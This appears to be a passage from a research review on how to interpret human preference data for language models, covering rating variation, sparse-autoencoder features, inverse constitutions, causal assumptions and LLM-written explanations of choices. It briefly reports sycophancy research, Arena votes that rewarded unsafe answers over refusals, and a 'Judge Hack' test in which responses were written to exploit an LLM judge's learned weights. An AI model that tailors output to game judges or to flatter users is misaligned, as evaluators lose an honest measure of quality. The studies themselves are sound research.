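People vary around the average weight of 5.56 points. Chen and colleagues estimated how much by separating variation between people from variation between one person's conversations. After they divided each rating by a measure of how widely that person's ratings varied, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven gives longer answers lower ratings. The weights on four other features, including coherence and refusals, also differed consistently between people.

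It is much harder to tell how a particular person differs from others than to show that people differ. The researchers split each participant's conversations randomly into two halves and estimated the person's weights from each half. The correlation between the two estimates averaged only about 0.02 across features, so a person's weights in one half were almost useless for predicting their weights in the other.

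People may still have stable tastes. When the researchers simulated people whose differences were as large as the estimated ones, the expected correlation for length was still only 0.04, because there isn't enough data. Six conversations with about four responses each give roughly 22 ratings. Comparing responses only within a conversation uses up six of these, which leaves 16 independent comparisons for estimating twelve weights. Hammond had 78 judgments per clinician for four cues. If reliability improves with more data in the usual way, a correlation of 0.5 for length would require roughly 65 conversations in each half.

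The evidence for the stable differences depends on the statistical model. For length, a method with fewer assumptions gave a range that included the possibility of no differences. Simulations supported the main method, but the other method's result is still a reason to treat the 0.17 as an estimate that other data could change.

Personal information also did little to improve prediction. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of unseen pairs correctly, and adding personal information raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 770. Comments about concrete features and a person's past taste for particular models each gave a gain of that size, but only the gain from comments was distinguishable from zero. The stronger pooled model gained 1.11 points, or about one pair in 90.

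Stated priorities did not detectably improve predictions in any of the four ways the researchers tried using them, and demographic information made predictions worse. Weights estimated for each person slightly improved predictions of the ratings themselves, but not predictions of which response the person would rate higher.

### Why stated priorities and ratings may not match

The 0.85 for others' perceptions counts against the idea that people have poor insight into their own preferences. Poor insight would explain the 0.00 for text proxies, but it would also predict a weak link for every other measure. People might instead know which qualities they value but be unaware of the cues that suggest those qualities to them. The survey had no question about length, so it couldn't test this for length, but the requests for shorter answers suggest that at least some people were aware of that cue.

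A mismatch between the quality and its measure explains the zero result better than poor self-knowledge does. Someone who cares about facts has no reason to reward capitalized words, so a failure to reward them is not evidence about self-knowledge. The same applies to any study that measures a quality by counting words and finds that people don't reward what they say they value.

An average of many people's ratings is also less noisy than a count from one short text, and that alone could strengthen its link with stated priorities. The composites predicted new participants' perceptions poorly, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.12, so noise may explain their lower figure. The averages also describe models, not individual responses, so the 0.85 means that people who valued an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it.

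The averages might only reflect general quality, since models that people thought helpful were usually also thought factual and well written. Chen and colleagues checked this by matching each priority with perceptions of a different attribute. The link fell to −0.06, from 0.93 when they tested others' perceptions without the other two measures, and general quality can't explain that drop.

Preferences also depend on context. People gave length more weight when their prompts were long or their topics controversial, and they penalized refusals less in controversial conversations. One weight per person can't capture this. However, accounting for context hardly changed the estimate of how much people differ in the weight they give length, so context influences preferences in addition to personal taste.

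Mismatched measurement and noise probably explain most of the pattern, but these data can't show how much each contributes. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment with deliberately varied features, questions about the same features in both abstract and concrete terms, and more judgments from each person. They added many of their analyses, including the comparison of the three measures, after their original plan. Their results also come from short answers by late-2023 models, and people may weigh length differently when answers are several pages long.

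### Two studies with other data

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned nearly two years after the original study and talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. When choosing among the first responses, they picked a version trained on their own past ratings 31.8% of the time, one trained on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and a version with a written description of the participant 17.7%. The difference between personal and pooled training was borderline statistically significant, which fits the small gains that Chen and colleagues found.

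Length predicted choices here too, and each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a response being chosen. The version with written descriptions gave the shortest answers, which explained much of its poor result. 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. So people's stated wishes can be very stable but still not help much in giving them responses they prefer.

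*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 readers about their reading tastes and then had them choose between literary passages in 100 pairs. A model trained on one reader's choices reached 75.8% accuracy, and one trained on majority choices reached 67.7%. The comparison is unfair, though it makes personal models look much better than the PRISM results do. The researchers tested each model after every round of training and reported its best score. This inflates accuracy much more when the test is small, and each test used only ten pairs for personal models but about 200 for majority choices. Someone who guessed at ten pairs, repeated this ten times and kept the best score would average about 74%. Successive rounds of training are not independent guesses, so the real inflation is smaller, but 75.8% is probably still too high.

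Adding the survey answers did not reliably improve predictions over using a reader's own choices. Part of the reason may be that the survey asked how much readers valued qualities such as a gripping plot and rich characters, but each passage was only about 150 words long, too short for much plot or character. A reader who values a gripping plot would have had little chance to choose a passage for it.

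## Finding the features that drive choices in large datasets

The twelve features that Chen and colleagues measured in PRISM left most of the variation in ratings unexplained. Any list that researchers write in advance can miss features that affect ratings, because it includes only those that somebody thought of. Other researchers search thousands of choices for features that nobody listed. They find patterns across many readers, but they need further assumptions or an experiment to show that a pattern produced the choices.

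A fixed list of concepts is still a good way to test a specific suspicion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues examined assistants' tendency to agree with the user. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, list it among studies that regress preferences on hand-defined concepts, and cite it as evidence that such agreement sways choices. Another study they describe used 29 concepts and found that people respond to politeness and to agreement with their own stance, while LLM judges prioritize factuality and safety.

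### Discovering features with a sparse autoencoder

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues first compare the two responses in each pair without using the choices. They convert each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one embedding from the other. People can't interpret the resulting numbers, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild the difference from 32 new numbers, of which only about four may be nonzero for a typical pair. This restriction encourages each of the 32 to track one recognizable feature, such as the use of emojis. A positive value means that response A has more of that feature, and a negative value means that B does.

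Next, a language model names each feature by reading five pairs with very high values on it and describing what separates the responses. A second language model, given only that description, marks which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature if these marks correlate with its values more than chance would explain, and about 20 of the 32 pass in a typical dataset. The average correlation is only 0.33, so a short description only roughly captures what a feature tracks. They advise people to treat the descriptions as a starting point and read the pairs themselves.

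The choices come in only at the third step, which fits a separate regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α allows for an overall tendency to choose one side. The weight β measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen among pairs with the same difference in length. The regression does not hold the other 31 features constant, so β can include some of their effects. For each of five datasets, the researchers also put the top ten features into a single regression, and 47 of the 50 still predicted choices.

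The first two steps are useful even without the third, because they show which preferences a dataset could reveal. If the two responses in each pair always have the same tone, for example, the dataset can't show whether people care about tone. The responses in PRISM differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Those in Community Alignment differ mostly in content, and they all came from one model that the researchers had prompted to express diverse values.

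To see how much the features explain, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model trained on the same choices. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a model gives response A a higher score in a pair that A won than in a pair that A lost. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | Reward model | Sparse features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
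| Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is impressive with about four active features per pair. The share is like Liang's completeness, but it uses a reward model instead of the best possible predictor. As with completeness, the share can be high even when the features are not the real reasons for people's choices.

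A more direct check compared the features with the written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators gave. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features in 60% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The features are therefore somewhat related to the stated reasons, though a third of the explanations were vague enough, or the judge lenient enough, to match features that did not apply.

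The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness may be the main reason for those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. In the bread question, an embedding would probably reflect that response A names a cause for the sunken loaf, but not that the cause is correct. The method could then attribute the baker's choice to "gives a specific cause" when the baker chose A because the cause was correct.

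### Surprising preferences and a test with changed labels

Many of the discovered preferences are familiar, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting. Others conflict across datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. Arena voters favour an informal tone, while PRISM participants strongly dislike it. PRISM participants also mark responses down for asserting definite opinions, and for declining to give any opinion on a controversial topic. Developers often mix such datasets when training a model, which may blur or cancel the preferences in each.

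In the Community Alignment dataset, a response that emphasized environmental sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. The annotators were probably rejecting off-topic answers. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalize sustainability even when someone has asked about it.

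On Arena, refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 points. The relabelling that made a reward model safer swapped the chosen and rejected labels of the 1,000 pairs on which this feature was strongest. The model's score on the safety part of the test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

This is a real experiment on the reward model, and it shows that those labels had made the model favour unsafe answers. Why the voters gave those labels is still unknown, since a voter might dislike being refused, want the forbidden content, or object to a lecture that came with the refusal.

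### Concepts proposed by a language model

Calderon and colleagues use a language model both to find the features and to name them. They collected 800 pairs of responses in each of eight domains and used half the pairs to find features. Five domains came from Reddit, including food, travel and legal questions, and one came from the programming site Stack Overflow. In these six, the "chosen" answer had at least 15 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. It was also posted later, so it had no head start in collecting votes, and was similar in length, so length is unlikely to explain the choice. The other two domains were a safety dataset and UltraFeedback, a general dataset. GPT-4 made the choices in UltraFeedback, so some of what the paper calls human preference is a model's.

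The language model read small batches of response pairs with their outcomes and proposed concepts that might explain the choices. The researchers merged duplicates and classed a concept as shared if it appeared in at least half of the domains. The other concepts, such as "Problem Diagnosis" and "Recipe Modification", are specific to particular domains. The model then compared the two responses in each pair on every concept, marking 1 if the first response fitted it better, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal or the concept was irrelevant. This row of numbers is the pair's concept vector.

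A hierarchical regression estimates the weights. In each domain d, a concept's weight is

β(d) = b + s(d),

where b is common to all domains and s(d) is the adjustment for that domain. Suppose clarity has a shared weight of 0.10 and an adjustment of 0.06 for food. Its weight for food questions is 0.16, which would raise an even chance of being chosen to about 54%. Training sets many weights to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. It also requires the shared weights to predict reasonably well without the adjustments, so that the explanation can apply to a new domain.

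The regression predicted about 66% of the human choices, roughly as many as the best LLM judge. In domains left out of training, it predicted about 63%. It predicted 78% to 85% of the LLM judges' verdicts, so the same kind of concepts explain those verdicts more fully than human choices.

In the human choices, clarity, authority and confidence were among the concepts with the most weight, while accuracy and factuality had none. GPT-4o gave accuracy and factuality some of its largest weights. Calderon and colleagues suggest that people without expertise favour answers that look expert but can't check whether they are right. This fits the baker who took a numbered list for a sign of expertise. But a penalty that sets weights to zero may also do so when a similar concept, such as expertise, already accounts for the effect. The zero weights are therefore weak evidence that readers don't care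 about accuracy.

The researchers tested the explanations in two practical ways. In the first test, called Judge Hack, they told a language model to write responses that followed the four concepts with the largest weights for a particular judge, then had that judge compare them with ordinary responses. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and GPT-4o mini as the writer, the guided responses won 86% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Responses guided by four random concepts won 65%. The advantage over random concepts appeared for all three judges, but a reward model called QRM rated one writer's guided responses no higher than the ordinary ones. This test is more persuasive than the regression because the researchers changed the responses and observed what the judge did. However, they changed four concepts at once, along with whatever else the instruction affected, and the judges were models,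 not people.

The second test, Tie Break, used the weights from human choices. LLM judges reversed their verdict in about 10% to 30% of pairs when the two responses were swapped. For these ties, the researchers asked the judge which response better followed four chosen concepts. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, random concepts improved agreement with people on these ties by 1.8 points, the concepts with the largest human weights improved it by 2.9, and the concepts that people weighted much more than the judge did improved it by 5.2. About a fifth of this judge's pairs were ties, so the largest gain is about one point over the whole dataset.

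### Choices compressed into written principles

In Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) work back from the judgments to the principles. A language model reads each pair of responses with its recorded choice and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as choosing the more polite response. The researchers group similar rules and keep one from each group. The model then applies every remaining rule to every pair, and the researchers rank the rules by the number of choices each one predicts correctly minus the number it predicts incorrectly. The top few rules become the constitution, and another model tries to reproduce the original choices by following it.

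It is hard to tell whether a constitution helps a model predict people's choices when the model already shares their preferences. On the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a constitution as with one, so the researchers reversed all the labels. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one drawn from 65 pairs. The constitution must have contained information about the data, because the model's own preferences usually favored the original choices.

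Findeis and colleagues tested a rule that selects the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". The rule applied to nearly all of the Arena choices and matched 57% of those it applied to. It describes a pattern in the votes, but few voters would give it as their reason. They may have seen the same responses as thorough.

The researchers also wrote constitutions for two individual Arena users, based on nine choices from one and twelve from the other. With so few choices, they had to test each constitution on the same choices it came from, and many other constitutions would probably have fitted those choices equally well. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions can explain the same data and that one cannot claim that a constitution reconstructs an individual's reasoning.

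Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 predicted choices after adjusting for the other features and for length, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also did not capture the Arena votes for unsafe answers. They tended to be broader than the features, as in "directly answers the user's question with specifics". Each method found predictive features that the other missed.

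### What would make a feature a cause

All three research groups caution that their methods do not establish causes. The sustainability result could mislead readers despite its clear label and strong prediction, because the annotators were probably reacting to irrelevance.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the conditions under which recorded choices do show causes. They treat the prompt and its two responses like a treatment in a medical trial, and the choice as the outcome. Each person has a choice that they would make for any pair, but the data contain only the choices for pairs they saw. Three assumptions allow researchers to infer the rest:

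1. Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make if given that pair.
2. Unconfoundedness: which pairs people see is unrelated to how they would choose.
3. Positivity: every pair has some chance of being shown.

The second assumption often fails when people write their own prompts, as they do on Arena and in PRISM. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions, get more technical answers and like technical answers better. Suppose half of a site's users are doctors, who choose a technical answer over a plain one 80% of the time, while other users do so 30% of the time. If doctors wrote the prompts for 90% of the pairs that offer this choice, the technical answer wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of them. If the site showed those pairs to users at random instead, the technical answer would win 55%, and the Bradley–Terry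 weight on technical language would fall from 1.10 to 0.20. Researchers can avoid the error by assigning prompts at random, or by analyzing doctors and other users separately if they know which users are doctors.

Positivity can't hold for whole texts, since nobody will ever see most possible responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to features. They assume that a limited set of features captures everything about the text that affects the choice, and that every combination of those features can occur. The second assumption is false when two features always occur together. The first is also hard to meet, and the embeddings that Movva and colleagues used probably violate it wherever readers care about correctness.

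### Rewriting a response twice

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the problem of options that differ in many ways at once. A controlled edit addresses this directly, because the two versions of a response should differ in only one way. Assigning the versions to readers at random ensures that the two groups of readers don't differ systematically.

Language models usually make the edits, and they change things they were told to leave alone. A model asked to make a film review more negative may also fix its spelling. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for this when measuring what reward models respond to. They rewrite the response to change the attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back. They compare these two rewrites and leave out the original. If the model fixes spelling every time it rewrites, both versions have correct spelling and the effect of the fix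 cancels out.

To test the method, the researchers chose an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. A reward model gave one such review a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero however many typos the researchers added. The estimates from single rewrites and from a plain comparison of the original reviews became steadily worse as they added more.

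Reber and colleagues prove that the correction works on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute. Correcting typos probably meets the first assumption. Changing the length may not, since a model that lengthens an answer can add facts and one that shortens it can remove them. Double rewriting would then count the value of those facts as an effect of length.

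With this method, the measured effect of length on several leading reward models was much smaller than in plain comparisons. Reber and colleagues conclude that the length bias reported in reward models may be mainly an artifact of those comparisons. The length result in PRISM concerned people's ratings, so this finding doesn't overturn it, but that result also came from comparing responses that differed in other ways.

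The direction of an edit can also matter. Adding a list to answers that lack one may have a different effect from removing lists from answers that have them, so Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately.

### One edit to the bread answer

Suppose researchers want to know how much the numbered list contributes to response A. A language model turns the list into ordinary paragraphs and, without being asked, also cuts the sympathetic opening. It then restores the list but not the opening. In the earlier example, A led B by 1.5. The list contributed 0.3 of that lead and the sympathetic opening contributed 0.1.

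| Version of A | Lead over B | Chance that a reader chooses it over B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 82% |
| List removed, opening lost | 1.1 | 75% |
| List restored, opening still missing | 1.4 | 80% |

The list appears to account for 0.4 of the lead when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but that figure also includes the effect of the opening. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct figure of 0.3, which is about five percentage points here.

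Reber and colleagues measured reward models, which can score any number of versions independently. In an experiment with people, each reader should compare only one rewrite with B. The experiment would need about 1,000 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points.

If 80% of readers choose the version with the list over B, and 75% choose the version without it over B, the researchers can claim that the list makes similar readers five percentage points more likely, on average, to prefer this answer to B. Methods that only search for patterns can't support this causal claim. But the result doesn't show how many readers the list swayed. It may have won over 5% of readers and put off nobody, or won over 25% and put off 20%.

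A large group of annotators can have the opposite preference to the overall trend. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's chance of winning by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs.

Among readers who chose the version with the list, then, anywhere from 6% (5 out of 80) to 31% (25 out of 80) could be people who would not have picked B without it. More readers would make the 80% and 75% more precise but would not narrow this range, because no reader chooses afresh both with and without the list. A reader picked at random from this group probably did not choose B because of the list. The baker, however, was not picked at random, and may have needed a list to follow while kneading.

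## Asking a language model why a person chose

An experiment can show how much a numbered list sways readers on average, but a developer may want to know why a particular baker chose response A. A language model can read the pair and write an explanation in seconds. It has learned from a lot of writing about what people like, so its explanation will usually be sensible. Whether the explanation is true of the baker depends on what evidence the model has. Researchers have tried five main ways of asking the model.

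| Way of asking | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a known choice | The request, both responses and the choice | A reason for that choice |
| List reasons for both sides | The request and both responses, without the choice | Several reasons to pick each response |
| Describe who would choose each | The request and both responses, with first one and then the other marked as preferred | A short description of someone who would prefer the marked response |
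| Propose a preference and check it | Some of a person's behaviour, then more of it | A statement of what the person likes, kept only if it fits the rest |
| Let the person correct it | A person's choices, then their corrections | A profile that the person has edited |

A language model asked to explain a known choice only has to find something good about the chosen response. If the baker chose A but a clerical error recorded the choice as B, the model could explain it by pointing out that B is brief.

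Hiding the person's choice from the model prevents it from working backwards from that choice to a justification. For the bread question, the model might list "likes step-by-step guidance" and "wants reassurance" as reasons to pick A, and "wants a quick answer" as a reason to pick B. These are only candidate reasons, and the list can't show which of them applied to the baker.

### Describing the person who would choose each response

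*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that some people have good reasons to prefer the response that most people reject. In the paper's example, someone asks about taking brownies to a cake sale. Most people prefer a simple, direct answer, but a practical person might prefer the other because it also explains how to package the brownies.

The researchers gave a language model a prompt and two responses, marked one response as chosen, and asked for a persona, a one-sentence description of a user who would prefer it. Then they swapped the labels and asked again, so each pair produced a persona for the chosen response and another for the rejected one. They told the model not to copy phrases from the responses, because copying would have made the task trivial. They tested nine models on 300 pairs from each of four datasets, which covered advice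 on sensitive topics, questions from Reddit, conversations with an assistant, and memory aids for vocabulary.

GPT-4o checked each persona by reading it with the pair and picking the response that such a user would prefer. The persona counted as accurate if that was the response it was written for. Personas from the best openly available model, LLaMA-3.1 405B, were accurate 91% of the time, and GPT-4o's judgments matched those of three doctoral students 90% of the time. LLaMA's personas for rejected responses were only 6 percentage points less accurate than those for chosen ones. Accuracy was lowest for the memory aids, and Balepur and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to ask people directly for their reasons in such specialized areas.

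The students also rated 80 of the personas. They found both kinds plausible, but thought the personas for rejected responses would fit fewer people.

Balepur and colleagues then trained a copy of LLaMA 8B, a small model, to write the chosen response when given the prompt and the matching persona. They trained a second copy on the same preference pairs without personas. They then gave both copies new prompts with personas, and an LLM judge compared their responses. Leaving out ties, the copy trained on personas won 63% of the comparisons on how well the response suited the persona, and 56% of those on general quality. Its advantage was larger for the less common needs described in the personas for rejected responses.

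The judge is not very reliable at deciding how well a response suits a persona, since its verdicts matched those of two of the researchers only 62% of the time. In a small test with people, eight students wrote 144 personas of their own and rated both copies' responses to them. On the advice questions, the responses from the copy trained on personas suited the students' needs significantly better and answered the questions just as well. On the conversation prompts, the improvement was minor.

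These results show that the personas are useful for training, but that could be so even if they don't accurately describe the people who made the original choices. The small model is trained on descriptions paired with responses that suit them, and it learns to match a response to a description. Suppose an annotator picked a detailed answer about animal cruelty laws only because it came first. The persona "prefers comprehensive, detailed information" would be false of that annotator, but it would still match the response, and the model would still learn from it how to write for someone who wants detail.

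### A convincing explanation for either choice

Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that many personas can explain the same preference, so they have no true answer to compare their personas with. In their example, a person asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". The person may want a vegetarian option, or may like the enthusiasm or the brevity. A judge given any of these three descriptions would probably pick the pizza answer, so all three would count as accurate.

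The small gap between the two kinds of persona is a success for training but a problem for attribution. Suppose a model's explanations for the response the person chose pass the judge's test 94% of the time, and its explanations for the other response pass 88% of the time. These figures fit an average of 91% and a gap of 6 points. Someone who thinks the baker was equally likely to have chosen either response then learns that the explanation for A has passed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the baker chose A rises from 50% to 94 / (94 + 88), or about 52%.

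So a convincing explanation is very weak evidence of which response the person chose, and even less useful for deciding between explanations of the same choice. All three explanations of the pizza choice pass the test, so it doesn't help to choose between them. One may still be correct, but finding out which requires evidence from outside the pair.

Some scoring methods reward explanations for being impressive. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (2025) includes a guide for scoring a model's guesses about a user's hidden preferences, which reserves its top scores for "a deeply insightful and highly creative leap" to a hidden motivation. The guide sensibly penalizes guesses that contradict what the user has stated, but a guess can avoid those penalties and still be false. Guessing that the baker was trying to recreate a dead grandmother's loaf would seem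 more insightful than guessing that the baker wanted to know what went wrong.

Another choice could narrow down why the person chose the pizza answer. If the same person later compares "Steak, obviously!" with a long, sober recipe for lentil curry, a vegetarian should pick the curry recipe, and someone who likes enthusiasm or brevity should pick the steak answer.

### Checking a preference against more behaviour

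*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference attribution" for the problem of understanding why a user picked a response. In its method, a language model reads a pair of responses without seeing the person's choice, guesses which one the person preferred, and explains the guess. If the guess was wrong, the explanation is discarded. The method repeats this on ten random selections of the person's pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the person's choices in other pairs. The model then writes a persona from these explanations and uses it to select examples of the person's past choices.

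The check removes some bad explanations but can't remove them all. With two responses, a model with a false theory of the person will still guess correctly about half the time, and more often if the true reason and the false one usually favor the same response. When there is little data, the best of ten sets is also likely to have won by luck. With only four pairs to check against, a worthless set of explanations has a 1 in 16 chance of predicting all four choices correctly, but there is a 48% chance that at least one of ten independent, worthless sets will do so.

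Ryan and colleagues tested the method on users of Arena and PRISM. The median user had only 7 pairs in Arena and 22 in PRISM. They kept mainly pairs on which LLM judges disagreed, which made the choices hard to predict. The table shows how often LLaMA 3.3 70B, used as a judge, predicted the person's choice.

| What the judge received besides the new pair | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 54.4% |
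| A written persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices with explanations | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Both | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The margins of error are about 4 points for Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. For this model, the person's past choices and the model's explanations of them probably helped, but the improvement may have come from the choices alone. The persona did not help, though it most resembles an attribution because it is a general statement of what the person likes. Smaller models did somewhat better with personas, but the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

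An earlier method, *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024), checks preferences one part at a time. In its writing task, an assistant drafts an email or a summary using the list of preferences it has inferred about the user so far. A language model compares the draft with the user's own version and revises the list to account for the differences. The assistant then drafts again from the new list, and the cycle can repeat up to three times. Because the draft is what the current list predicts the user would write, any difference from the user's version points to something the list has missed or got wrong.

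PREDICT also splits compound preferences. It might turn "write as if the events could happen, with emojis" into "use conditional expressions" and "use emojis". The language model then scores several of the user's texts against each part, from −2 (strongly contradicts it) to +2 (strongly confirms it). PREDICT drops a part if its average score is below 0.25 and it has been tested against at least two texts.

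For example, three emails might score +2, +1 and 0 for emojis, but +1, −1 and 0 for conditional expressions. The averages are 1 and 0, so the method keeps the emoji preference and drops the one for conditional expressions. Without the split, it might have dropped both. The method could also drop a preference that rarely comes up. If a baker wants sympathy only after a failed loaf, one message about a failed loaf might score +1 and four ordinary questions 0, which averages only 0.2.

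The full method scored 41.0% better on the writing tasks than an earlier method that inferred preferences in a single step. It also did well in a simple grid world, where simulated users collected objects in colours and shapes they liked. The researchers had written the users' preferences themselves, so they could check the inferred preferences against the true ones, which is impossible with ordinary preference pairs. A weakness of the writing tests is that GPT-4o both played the users and inferred their preferences. A simulated user is also an easy case when its preferences are a short list of sentences, because the method returns its answer in the same form.

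A stricter test is whether the preference predicts a different kind of decision. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car. If the user then asks for a flight without naming a class, an assistant that has inferred a preference for low cost will choose economy, while one that has only recorded "rents compact cars" has no basis for choosing a class.

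Yoon and colleagues' method, PREFINE, maintains a written hypothesis about what the user prefers. After each session, a language model proposes a new version, and a verifier, which is also a language model, compares it with everything the user has done so far. If the record doesn't support the proposal, the verifier returns it with comments, and the model can revise it up to five times. On the test with unseen settings and no hints from the current conversation, GPT-5 scored 21% when it received the user's full history and 40% when it used PREFINE. On settings that had already appeared several times in the history, the scores were 53% and 82%. They found that the gains came from the verification, not the repeated revision.

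This test comes close to Steinhardt's standard of predicting accurately beyond the situations that produced the data. It is easier than real life, because the researchers defined only five preferences, assembled some histories from unrelated conversations, and made sure behaviour supporting the preference always outnumbered behaviour against it. A similar test for the baker would start from the proposal "wants to know the cause of a problem" and check whether it predicts the baker's choice on a question about a leaking tap.

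### Comparing explanations with annotators' own

Researchers can also ask annotators to write down their reasons and compare these with a model's. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the CLEF 2025 conference that scored explanations as well as predictions. Fifteen native English speakers compared pairs of responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote an explanation for each judgment. For each criterion they chose A, B, "both are good" or "both are bad", so a random guess was right 25% of the time.

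The competing systems had to predict the judgments and explain them. GPT-4o then decided whether each explanation agreed with the annotator's. The table gives averages over the five criteria.

| System | Correct predictions | Explanations that agreed with the annotator's |
|---|---|---|
| VerbaNexAI | 57.0% | 33.0% |
| UTK | 38.7% | 18.4% |
| Organizers' baseline | 29.7% | 24.3% |

At least about 42% of VerbaNexAI's correct predictions came with explanations that did not match the annotators'. UTK predicted more judgments correctly than the baseline did, but its explanations agreed with the annotators' less often. All three systems scored between 83 and 87 out of 100 on a standard measure of text similarity, so the measure did little to distinguish them.

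Only two teams received an official ranking, and the winner used a model with one billion parameters, so these figures don't show what much larger models can do. The annotators may also have confabulated the reasons they gave.

A model can also interview the person before answering. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, let models ask a limited number of questions to discover a hidden fact, for example, that a user asking about restaurants in Mumbai avoids spicy food. Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and how much was hidden. But GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to answer truthfully from a fixed list. Real people may not know their preferences well enough to do that.

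### From reasons to named dimensions

Wojtowicz and colleagues list reasons for both sides and later let people correct the inferences. Their method, weights to words, has five stages:

1. The researchers sample 100 pairs of options from a collection, such as a set of films, and include both similar and dissimilar pairs.
2. A language model lists five reasons to choose each option, without knowing what anyone chose. The prompt asks for general tastes that would apply to many other options.
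3. The model groups the resulting 1,000 or so reasons into themes, and condenses the themes into ten or fifteen named dimensions. "Action intensity", for example, runs from minimal physical conflict to frequent, fast-paced conflict.
4. For each dimension, an LLM judge compares options two at a time and picks the one with more of that quality. A Bradley–Terry model turns these verdicts into a score for every option.
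5. A regression finds the direction in the space of embeddings that best reproduces the scores.

The stages use no human choices, so the dimensions are the model's hypotheses about what might matter to people. The choices come in when the researchers fit a preference model for each participant. If δ is the difference between two options' embeddings, a list of 4,096 numbers, and the columns of V are the ten named directions, then

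u = Vᵀδ

is a list of only ten numbers. Each number measures how much more of one named quality the first option has. The preference model now needs ten weights, θ, and predicts that the person will choose the first option with probability σ(θ·u). This step, called projection, discards every difference that has no name. It accounts for the gain of 7 to 8 percentage points over ten random directions.

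The researchers used only 50 texts for responses from AI assistants and did not test the dimensions on anyone's choices. The 15 named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation among these texts, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. Fifteen directions chosen purely to capture variation covered about 43%. The 6% describes how the texts differ, not how people choose between them, so the dimensions could still include many of the things that readers care about.

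The 15 dimensions include conciseness, structure, emotional resonance and practicality, but not correctness, and this omission is more worrying for preference attribution. The model was prompted to avoid general judgments of quality and to name the types of content that attract particular people. That is reasonable for films, but if the baker chose A because it gave the right cause, none of the 15 dimensions could describe that reason.

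### Letting people correct the inferences

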